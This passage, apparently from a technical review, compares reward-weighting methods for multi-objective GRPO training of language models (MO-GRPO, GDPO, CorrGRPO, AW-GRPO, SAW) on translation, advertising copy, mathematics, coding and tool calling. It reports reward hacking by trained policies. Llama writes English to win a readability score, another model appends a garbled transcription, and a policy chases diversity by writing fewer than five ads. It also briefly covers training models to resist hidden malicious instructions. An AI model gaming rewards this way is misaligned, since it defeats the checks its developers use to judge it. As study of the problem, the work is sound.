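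GPT-4o-mini again judged the results against the untrained model's, with a reference translation and instructions to consider both accuracy and readability.

| Model and target language | BLEURT: untrained, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Readability measure: untrained, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Judge's win rate: GRPO, Dr. GRPO, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 | 66.0%, 68.4%, 76.8% |
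| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 | 53.0%, 69.6%, 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 | 35.6%, 42.6%, 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73, 0.71, 0.73 | −2.73, −3.20, −2.85 | 53.9%, 62.4%, 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.69, 0.62, 0.71 | −2.44, −2.98, −2.55 | 33.2%, 28.3%, 71.7% |

MO-GRPO had the highest win rate in all five cases and never lowered BLEURT. The theorem fits the Japanese runs, where jReadability had a larger standard deviation than BLEURT throughout training with GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues link Llama's especially severe failure to an unusually large spread in its readability scores.

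Qwen's Japanese translations hardly changed on either training score under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred them 88.8% of the time, the highest figure in the table. Either the translations improved in a way that neither reward measured, or the judge responded to a feature that has little to do with accuracy or readability. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores and uses a single judge, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one figure.

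Llama's outputs show how the readability score outweighed BLEURT. When the GRPO-trained model wrote an English sentence instead of Japanese, jReadability scored it 0.99, and BLEURT, which should have caught the problem, still scored it 0.57. MO-GRPO's Japanese translation scored 0.40 on jReadability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The plain sum is therefore higher for the English sentence, at 1.56 against 1.09. In a group of only these two texts, standardising each reward separately would give both an advantage of zero, because each text leads on one reward, so training would favour neither.

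Ichihara and colleagues then measured how often Llama failed to write Chinese when translating into Chinese. They also tried to fix the reward directly by giving a TRank of 10, far worse than any normal score, to any output that a language detector classed as non-Chinese.

| Training of Llama | Non-Chinese output, original reward | Non-Chinese output, with language penalty | Win rate, original reward | Win rate, with language penalty |
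|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO led GRPO by 38.5 points on the judge's win rate with the original reward, but by only 2.5 points with the penalty. Most of its advantage therefore came from limiting the damage from a reward that omitted the target language. When a designer can name the missing constraint and a program can check it, adding the check provides most of the benefit. Standardising each reward separately is more useful against errors that nobody has noticed yet. The same translation task has also been used to test AW-GRPO, which changes the weights during training.

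### Is staying put a success?

In a further experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with two rewards in direct conflict. One was a learned quality reward that tends to favour long answers. The other was a length reward, which was 1 for an answer within 10% of the length of a reference answer and fell as the length moved further outside that range.

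| Training | Qwen: quality | Qwen: length | Llama: quality | Llama: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO raised the quality score but lowered the length score, as expected from the theorem. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues argue that when two important rewards conflict, staying close to the original model is the best behaviour.

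That argument would be convincing if the original model already struck the best available balance. A length score of 0.42 out of 1 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the experiment does not show whether a model could raise it without losing quality. A run trained on the length reward alone would have helped, as would an independent judge like the one in the translation task. On the current evidence, the original model does about as well as the MO-GRPO one without the extra training.

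The formula tends to produce this standstill. When two standardised rewards have a correlation of $\rho$, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which shrinks to zero as $\rho$ approaches −1. MO-GRPO does not scale the sum back up, and the penalty for leaving the starting model does not shrink with it. When the rewards conflict strongly, the penalty therefore has more relative weight and keeps the policy close to the starting model. This is a good result for a designer who only wants to avoid trading length for quality, but a failure to learn the task if there is a firm word limit that the model often breaks. The experiment is only a rough stand-in for a word limit, because its target was the length of a reference answer rather than a limit stated in the request.

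### Different results, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) arrived at almost the same formula in *GDPO*, starting from a different problem. They were working on models that have to satisfy several checks at once, and noticed that GRPO gives identical advantages to groups with very different results.

Their simplest case has two texts and two pass/fail checks. In one group, the first text fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first text again fails both but the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second group, so both groups have advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of texts. Dividing by the number of texts, as in the slogan example, would give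 −1 and +1.) They argue that passing both checks should produce a stronger signal than passing one. Standardising each check separately and then adding the results achieves this, with advantages of ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that with any fixed weights, two texts with the same weighted sum of rewards always get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. The overlong slogan and the dull one are an example, since they tie at a weight of 2.

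Whether that is a fault depends on the weights. If compliance is worth a weight of 2, the two slogans are equally good and should get the same advantage. Liu and colleagues show that standardising separately produces many more distinct advantage values as groups grow, but more values help only if they are closer to what the designer wants. The argument for standardising separately is stronger for comparisons between groups, where GRPO discards how far ahead the better text was.

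One of Liu and colleagues' own examples also fails. Three texts each pass exactly one of two checks: the first two pass the first check and the third passes the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Standardising each check separately does the same, although Liu and colleagues write that it would not, because the two standardised scores cancel exactly for every text. This happens in any group where every text passes exactly one of two equally weighted checks, so neither method gives a training signal when each text is either good or compliant but not both.

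Their method, GDPO, has one more step than MO-GRPO. After adding the standardised rewards, it standardises the result again across the whole batch, which contains the texts for many prompts. Each group's advantages already average zero, so in practice this step divides every advantage by the same number. It stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards, and it keeps the differences between groups that GRPO's own division removes. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

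The first experiment was on tool calling, in which a model has to call outside programs in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, though the wider range of the correctness reward may also have contributed.

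### What a rare violation costs

The mathematics experiments more closely resemble writing to a word limit. Models had to solve competition problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one pass/fail reward for a right answer and another for keeping to the limit. The results on AIME, a difficult school competition, were as follows.

| Model | Untrained: correct, too long | GRPO: correct, too long | GDPO: correct, too long |
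|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both methods reduced accuracy on these problems, but GDPO reduced it less. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four.

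Both rewards here are pass/fail, so neither has a wider scale. Their spreads still differ, because the spread of a pass/fail reward depends on how often texts fail. Let $v$ be the violation rate within a group. The reward for compliance then has a mean of $1-v$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Standardising gives a violating text

$$\frac{0-(1-v)}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},$$

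and gives a compliant one $+\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$.

| Violating texts in a group of 16 | Standardised score of a violating text | Standardised score of a compliant text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 15 | −0.26 | +3.87 |
| 16 | no signal | no signal |

The penalty for a violation is thus almost four times as large when it is the only one in the group as when half the group shares it. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, and both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps. After that, most violations in the GDPO runs would have been rare and therefore heavily penalised. This probably explains part of GDPO's tighter control of length, although Liu and colleagues did not test it.

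The high cost can distort priorities. Suppose eight of 16 answers are right, and one of those eight is too long.

| Answer | Number in the group | Add, then standardise | Standardise each, then add | Standardise each, with length rewarded only for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 | +2.13 |
| Right, too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −1.88 |

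The plain sum treats a right answer that is too long and a short wrong answer as equally bad. Standardising each reward separately pushes the long right answer down almost four times as hard as the short wrong one. That is appropriate if the length limit is absolute, but if the limit is a mild preference, the method penalises violations too heavily, and more so as the policy gets better at keeping to the limit.

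Liu and colleagues wanted to prioritise correctness, so they first lowered the weight on length. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all left fewer than 2% of AIME answers over the limit, and even a weight of 0.25 raised this only to 3.9%. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. The arithmetic above is consistent with that explanation, since the long right answer in the example group still has a clearly negative advantage at a weight of 0.5 and breaks even only at about 0.25.

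Their remedy was a conditioned reward, which rewards meeting the length limit only if the answer is also right. In the last column of the example, the long right answer is now slightly above average, and wrong answers are far below. In training, this change raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and violations from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weights also became easier to use, since lowering them now led to more long answers in a fairly regular way.

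The same conditioned reward worked for programming problems. On four benchmarks, GDPO's solutions passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than GRPO's, with similar violation rates. When a third reward penalised code that crashed, solutions from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes.

For writing under a hard limit, the condition has to be reversed, so that quality is rewarded only if the text complies. Standardising alone doesn't ensure this. A violating text still becomes more likely when its quality is more than $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ standard deviations above the group's average. If seven texts in eight exceed the limit, that threshold is only 0.38, and the 19-word slogan, at 0.94 above the average, would easily exceed it. Like the fixed-weight sum, separate standardising is therefore weak where violations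 are common. It also gives no signal about the constraint when every text violates it.

A designer also can't make a violation count for more just by enlarging the penalty. In a group of $G$ texts, no standardised score can be further from zero than $\sqrt{G-1}$. Ichihara and colleagues sampled eight translations per prompt, so a single non-Chinese one would get about −2.65 whether its TRank penalty was 10 or 1,000. The penalty would also inflate the standard deviation, which would shrink the standardised differences in readability among the other seven. A larger weight has to be applied after standardising, and the same choice between before and after arises with methods that use Lagrange multipliers.

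Verifier mistakes also do more harm. If the verifier wrongly fails one good text in a group of 16, perhaps because a required phrase was in bold, that text gets the full −3.87, which outweighs almost any lead in quality.

Rewards that hardly vary cause a similar problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences as large as meaningful ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which every attempt at a long task fails and a very small auxiliary reward supplies all the remaining variation. GRPO then enlarges that reward until it drives the update, and the paper traces catastrophic training failures to the division by the standard deviation. Standardising each reward separately applies this division to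 every reward in every group, so a quality score that barely distinguishes four equally good slogans would count as much as one that separates good from bad.

### Allowing for correlated rewards

Rewards can also overlap. If a designer checks a slogan's length in words and again in characters, separate standardising counts nearly the same information twice. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, propose a way to account for such correlations. They leave the sum of the rewards as it is and change what GRPO divides it by:

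$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l \left(R_{l,i} - \bar R_l\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group, and each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself. GRPO's denominator has the same form but uses covariances, which grow with the rewards' spreads. In Hu and colleagues' example of four outputs and three rewards, the third reward accounts for 91% of GRPO's sum of covariances, although its correlation with each of the other two is only 0.11. When correlations replace the covariances, the correlation of 0.98 between the first two rewards adds far more to the sum than their correlations with the third, and the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32.

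For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the new denominator is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. It equals 2 if the rewards are duplicates, so counting the same reward twice does not double the advantage. It is about 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches $-1$. The same lead in total reward therefore produces a larger update in groups where the rewards conflict.

This correction has a limited effect. Every text in a group has the same denominator, so changing it cannot reorder the texts or turn a positive advantage negative, as Hu and colleagues prove in an appendix. The 19-word slogan, which gets +0.55 from GRPO at a weight of 1, gets +0.62 from CorrGRPO. Two overlapping length checks still count double relative to quality, and the most variable reward still dominates the sum.

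Each group's contribution changes relative to the others. A change of scale common to all groups probably matters little. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW, the usual optimiser, makes GRPO-style training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards.

The reported gains are still considerable. Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models to write programs, using seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing tests and speed. The figures are the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged across four benchmarks.

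| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

In tool calling, a 7-billion-parameter model got 63.4% of calls fully correct with GRPO and 67.6% with CorrGRPO, a difference of only about three examples in a test set of 80. A third task comes closest to the conflict between quality and constraints. Models had to complete a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, with one pass/fail reward for each aim. On a separate benchmark, CorrGRPO cut the success rate of such attacks from 13.5% to 6.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 13.9% to 8.0% for Qwen3-8B.

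The reason a change of scale helps this much is unclear. Because CorrGRPO no longer divides by the spread of the total reward, it resembles Dr. GRPO, and groups with large differences in reward contribute more. Hu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include Dr. GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from using the correlations and how much from dropping that division. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO brought no clear gain. The average for the 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 48.9% to 48.2%.

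### Tests by other researchers

The coding table is also an independent test of GDPO, and its results are less favourable to it than Liu and colleagues' own. GDPO and GRPO score within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO leads by 1.6 points only at the largest.

Other comparisons favour standardising each reward separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with two reward signals, one of them the model's certainty about its own answers. With separate standardising, accuracy on a set of school problems peaked at 73.0% and stayed near that level, whereas when the signals were added first, it peaked early and slowly declined. *ProMORNA* (2026) found a sharper contrast outside language, in messenger RNA design. Under a weighted sum of five scores, two improved and the other three deteriorated, while training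 with MO-GRPO remained stable. The MO-GRPO run also used an extra damping mechanism that the weighted-sum run lacked, so standardising may not explain the whole difference.

By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, has a chapter on GDPO called "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". For runs in which the reward rises while test results fall, the book directs readers to a reward gated on correctness. Small runs by one practitioner are weak evidence against the method, but they agree with the Chinese translation result, where checking the missing requirement directly closed most of the gap that standardising had opened.

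## Weights that change as training proceeds

Rewards improve at different speeds during training, so a weight that suits the start may not suit the end. In a fixed-weight sum, the weight on compliance must be above 12 to discourage the 19-word slogan when only one text in eight complies, but only about 1.7 when seven in eight do. If the weight were still 12 at that point, compliance would far outweigh quality in any group that still contains a violation.

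Rewards can rise at very different speeds during training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the tool-calling task from the GDPO experiments, which has separate rewards for correctness and format. The correctness reward rose steeply and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise and increased mostly afterwards. The wider scale of the correctness reward may have contributed to this difference.

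A reward that has levelled off can still affect training, especially under GDPO, which enlarges the small differences that remain. He and colleagues regard these differences as mostly noise. That seems right for a graded quality score, but less so for a word limit. If one text in 16 still exceeds the limit, the violation is real. A rule that lowers the weight of every nearly satisfied reward also lowers the penalty for that violation.

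### Slowing down the fastest reward

AW-GRPO (auto-weighted GRPO) takes weight away from whichever reward is rising fastest. Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, fit a straight line to each reward's values over the last several steps and use its slope $s_k$ to update the reward's weight $\alpha_k$:

$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha_k\, e^{-\eta s_k},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\big), \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

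The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond. Clipping keeps each weight within bounds, and the division makes them sum to 1. Suppose $\eta = 1$, two rewards have weights of 0.5 each, and their slopes are +0.2 and −0.1. Multiplying the weights by the exponentials gives 0.41 and 0.55, and dividing by their sum gives 0.43 and 0.57, so the declining reward gains influence.

Successive updates multiply, so the exponents add up. A slope is a gain per step, and the sum of the slopes is therefore roughly a reward's total gain since training began. If two weights start out equal and clipping plays no part, their ratio after many steps is about

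$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2} \approx e^{-\eta(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the total gain of reward $k$. The weights thus depend on how far each reward has come, and not on how far it still has to go.

Ichihara and Jinnai tested the rule on translation into easily readable Japanese, using the Sarashina model and the same two metrics as the MO-GRPO experiments. The results are averages over three training runs.

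| Training | BLEURT (accuracy) | jReadability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| AW-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.80 |

GRPO gained readability but lost accuracy, while AW-GRPO gained most of the same readability and kept accuracy steady. GPT-4o-mini preferred AW-GRPO's translations to GRPO's 74.5% of the time. Training on BLEURT alone raised the BLEURT score to 0.70, whereas AW-GRPO only kept accuracy from falling. In a separate set of runs with the same model, MO-GRPO reached 0.69 on BLEURT and 0.76 on jReadability, so neither AW-GRPO nor MO-GRPO is better on both scores.

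One pair of translations shows the kind of exploit the new weights had to prevent. The models trained with GRPO and AW-GRPO wrote the same Japanese sentence, but the GRPO model added a garbled transcription in Latin letters. The addition raised the readability score from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72. With equal weights, it clearly increases the combined reward. During AW-GRPO training the weights averaged 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.31 for jReadability, and with those weights the longer version still scores slightly higher (0.807 against 0.802). The BLEURT weight would have to exceed 0.70 to reverse the order, so in this example the rule nearly removed the incentive to add the transcription, but not completely.

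The experiment also doesn't show whether the weights needed to change during training. Ichihara and Jinnai did not run GRPO with fixed weights of 0.69 and 0.31, which might have done as well. Their method remains useful if it finds suitable weights in a single run, because a designer would otherwise have to search for them. It also seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. On a text simplification task where the two metrics rarely conflict, both methods scored 0.65 on BLEURT, and readability was 0.49 with GRPO and 0.48 with AW-GRPO.

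### The advertising experiment

The second test is closer to the slogan task. Ichihara and Jinnai trained Qwen3-4B on 8,400 requests, using advertising copy from the Japanese company CyberAgent. Each request listed keywords and a character limit, such as 7 to 15 characters, and asked for five different ads. The weights changed during training for three quality rewards. BLEU and BLEURT both compare an ad with a copywriter's version, and a diversity score rises as the ads become less alike.

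Four programs, called validators, checked length, brackets, repeated symbols and some other rules. Each gave a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The validators were separate from the adaptive weighting, so AW-GRPO never raised the weight on the length limit. The table covers 500 test requests, or 2,500 ads, and averages three training runs.

| Training | Length violations | Bracket errors | Requests without five ads |
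|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no validators | not measurable | not measurable | 500 |
| AW-GRPO, no validators | 153 | 13 | 4 |
| GRPO with validators | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| AW-GRPO with validators | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement in length came from the validators, which cut AW-GRPO's violations from 153 to 34. The weighting explains at most the drop from 50 to 34, and part of that may come from a change of scale. AW-GRPO's three quality weights always sum to 1, whereas Ichihara and Jinnai describe giving every reward a weight of 1 as common practice. If their GRPO runs did this, the quality rewards had a total weight of 3, and each validator's penalty counted three times as much relative to quality under AW-GRPO. A fair comparison would then divide GRPO's quality weights by three.

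The statistical evidence for the smaller difference is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of about 0.039 is one-sided, so it counts only chance results in favour of AW-GRPO. The two-sided value is about 0.08. The test also treats all 2,500 ads as independent, although each request produced five of them. However, the counts varied by only about 2 across the three training runs, which suggests that the difference would recur on these requests.

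Adaptive weighting had a much larger effect without validators. GRPO failed to produce five ads for any of the 500 requests, while AW-GRPO failed on only four. Ichihara and Jinnai explain that the GRPO policy optimized only one of its three rewards, the diversity score, which it could earn with fewer than five ads. AW-GRPO's weights moved little, with the weight on diversity averaging 0.27 compared with 0.33 in an equal split. A small change in the weights may therefore have been enough to prevent GRPO's total failure, but adding validators also prevented it, without any change in the weights.

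The difference in length violations between GRPO and AW-GRPO almost disappeared when Ichihara and Jinnai added a fifth validator, which required the keywords. GRPO had 75 violations and AW-GRPO had 72, and both included 96.9% of the keywords. Violations rose for both methods, perhaps because some keywords use up much of the character limit.

Evidence on the quality of the ads is mixed. With the original four validators, AW-GRPO's ads were more varied and slightly more readable. But a click simulator built on a large language model chose GRPO's ads 74.8% of the time when keywords were not required, and AW-GRPO's 72.2% of the time when they were. A company that wants clicks could reasonably conclude from the 74.8% figure that AW-GRPO was worse, despite its fewer violations. However, no real users saw the ads, so the simulator's choices may not match what people would click.

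### Following the gradients

A different approach looks at how training on one reward affects the others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, compute a separate gradient $g_k$ for each reward, which is the change in the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. They then set

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\, I_k\right), \qquad I_k = g_k \cdot \sum_j g_j,$$

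and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The constant $\mu$ dampens the changes. $I_k$ is the squared length of the reward's own gradient plus its overlap with the other gradients. A reward gains weight if it still has a lot to teach the model and if learning it also helps the other rewards. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough, so no weight collapses to zero.

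In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with three pass/fail rewards: one for a correct answer, one for a concise answer and one for a clearly laid-out answer. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on correctness kept growing. With GRPO, the model trained with adaptive weights averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.98. Models trained with three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy, but used 831 to 861 tokens per answer and scored 0.95 to 0.96 on clarity.

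One of these fixed settings gave conciseness a weight of 0.25, close to where the adaptive weight settled, and still produced longer answers. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that changing the weights can work better than holding them near their final values. The evidence is fragile, though, because the training settings mattered about as much as the weighting. When Lu and colleagues ran fixed weights with a different learning-rate schedule, GRPO reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97.

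After each step, their second method checks whether the model has reached a new best trade-off between the rewards, and multiplies every reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 accordingly. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to a whole group, so if GRPO ran in its usual form, this method should have left its advantages unchanged. Yet with one set of weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. In that case, differences of this size can arise by chance.

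Lu and colleagues report that their methods helped least when they trained Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shortening these models' answers consistently reduced accuracy, and dynamic weights brought only limited gains. Writing under a tight word limit often involves the same conflict. Weighting the rewards is easier when the policy can improve both at once.

### Weighting by relative spread

He and colleagues avoid the separate gradients. SAW, their stage-aware weighting, gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its scores in the current batch divided by their mean $\mu_k$:

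$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

A reward with high and nearly uniform scores gets little weight, while one with low and scattered scores gets a lot. The weights can apply to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the separately standardised ones in GDPO.

This works out neatly for a pass/fail constraint. If a share $v$ of texts break it, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$, which is 0.26 when one text in 16 violates the constraint, 1 when half do and 3.87 when 15 in 16 do. In the GDPO version, this value multiplies the standardised scores. If every group has the same violation rate, the results are

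$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}\,\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}} = -1 \quad\text{for a violating text, and}\quad \frac{v}{1-v} \quad\text{for a compliant one.}$$

Before the weights are rescaled, the penalty for a violation is constant, and the only compliant text in a group of 16 gets +15. SAW thus puts the most weight on a constraint for prompts whose limits the policy rarely meets, which is where fixed weights are weakest.

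The slogan group shows both the benefit and the main flaw of SAW. Quality has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.60, so its coefficient of variation is 0.21, compared with 1 for the verifier. In the GRPO version, SAW therefore weights compliance 4.7 times as heavily as quality. This is well above the factor of 3 needed to penalize the overlong slogan, whose advantage falls to −0.27. Subtracting 5 from every quality score leaves the differences between slogans unchanged, but it lowers the mean to 2.5 and the factor to 1.6, so the overlong slogan becomes more likely again.

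Such shifts are a practical problem because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and measure scores from the reward's minimum when it is known. For a learned reward with no known minimum, they suggest using the lowest score in the batch, but they did not test this suggestion.

SAW improved tool calling slightly. On a benchmark of function calls, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. Lu and colleagues' gradient method did about as well in three of the four cases, but it made each training step take 159% to 189% longer, while SAW added less than 3%.

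He and colleagues trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, a task closer to the conflict between text quality and constraints. Gemini 3 Flash scored the summaries for quality and conciseness from 0 to 10.

| Training | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 7.35 |
| GRPO | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO with SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 |

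SAW improved both scores under both GRPO and GDPO, with the clearest gain in quality under GRPO. GDPO without SAW did about as well as GRPO with it, so the two methods partly solve the same problem. The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so these results show that SAW helps a policy earn its rewards, but not whether the summaries improved by an independent standard.

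### Weighting by the room left to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a reward's average level directly. They take its mean $\bar r_k$ over the batch, compute how much of its possible range it has already covered, and reduce its weight accordingly:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

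The weights apply to separately standardised rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is the same as GDPO, and a larger $\gamma$ moves more weight away from rewards near their maximum. This measure of closeness doesn't depend on a reward's scale or zero point, but it requires known limits, which a learned quality score usually lacks.

For a pass/fail constraint, the room left is simply the violation rate $v$. If all groups share that rate, a violating text's weighted score is

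$$-v^{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}} = -v^{\,\gamma - 1/2}\,\sqrt{1-v}.$$

As violations become rarer, the penalty for each one therefore grows if $\gamma < 1/2$ and shrinks towards zero if $\gamma > 1/2$.

| Violating texts in a group of 16 | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | −0.97 | −0.24 |
| 4 | −1.73 | −0.87 | −0.43 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.50 |

Suppose only one text in a group of 16 violates the constraint, its quality is one standard deviation above the group's average, and that average is halfway up the quality range. At $\gamma = 0$, the text's advantage before the final rescaling is 1 − 3.87, or −2.87. At $\gamma = 0.75$, the quality term is 0.59 and the penalty is 0.48, so the total is +0.11 and the text becomes more likely. The sign changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.65 in this example, and Wang and colleagues derive the general condition.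 The change corrects GDPO's excessive penalty for rare violations when the limit is soft, but it brings the violations back when the limit is hard.

The experiments show that trade-off. In mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for short ones, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it exceeded a 4,000-token budget more often in 10 of them. The highest rate was only 1.7%, and each configuration had a single training run. In a programming task, with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors, the pass rate rose on three of four benchmarks, but errors also became more common on three.

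A more controlled comparison used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. The rewards below are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.485 | 0.966 |
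| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.540 | 0.899 |

Among the saturation-aware runs, every gain in correctness came with a lower length reward. But at $\gamma = 0.75$, the method was correct more often than SAW at nearly the same length reward. On four outside benchmarks, it averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for SAW, and both methods' answers averaged about 855 tokens. However, each method's results varied by about 2 points between runs.

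A constraint may appear to have room for improvement that training cannot achieve. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of compliant texts, the measured violation rate can never fall below 5%, so the constraint keeps some weight however much the model improves. Wang and colleagues tested a harsher case by setting the length reward to zero for about 30% of responses, regardless of their length. The share of correct answers fell by 2.1 points at $\gamma = 0.75$ and 2.3 points with SAW, compared with 5.9 points for GDPO. Both adaptive rules withstood the noise fairly well, but these are single runs. At a 10% error rate, no method lost more than 0.4 points.

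### Raising a weight when a target is missed

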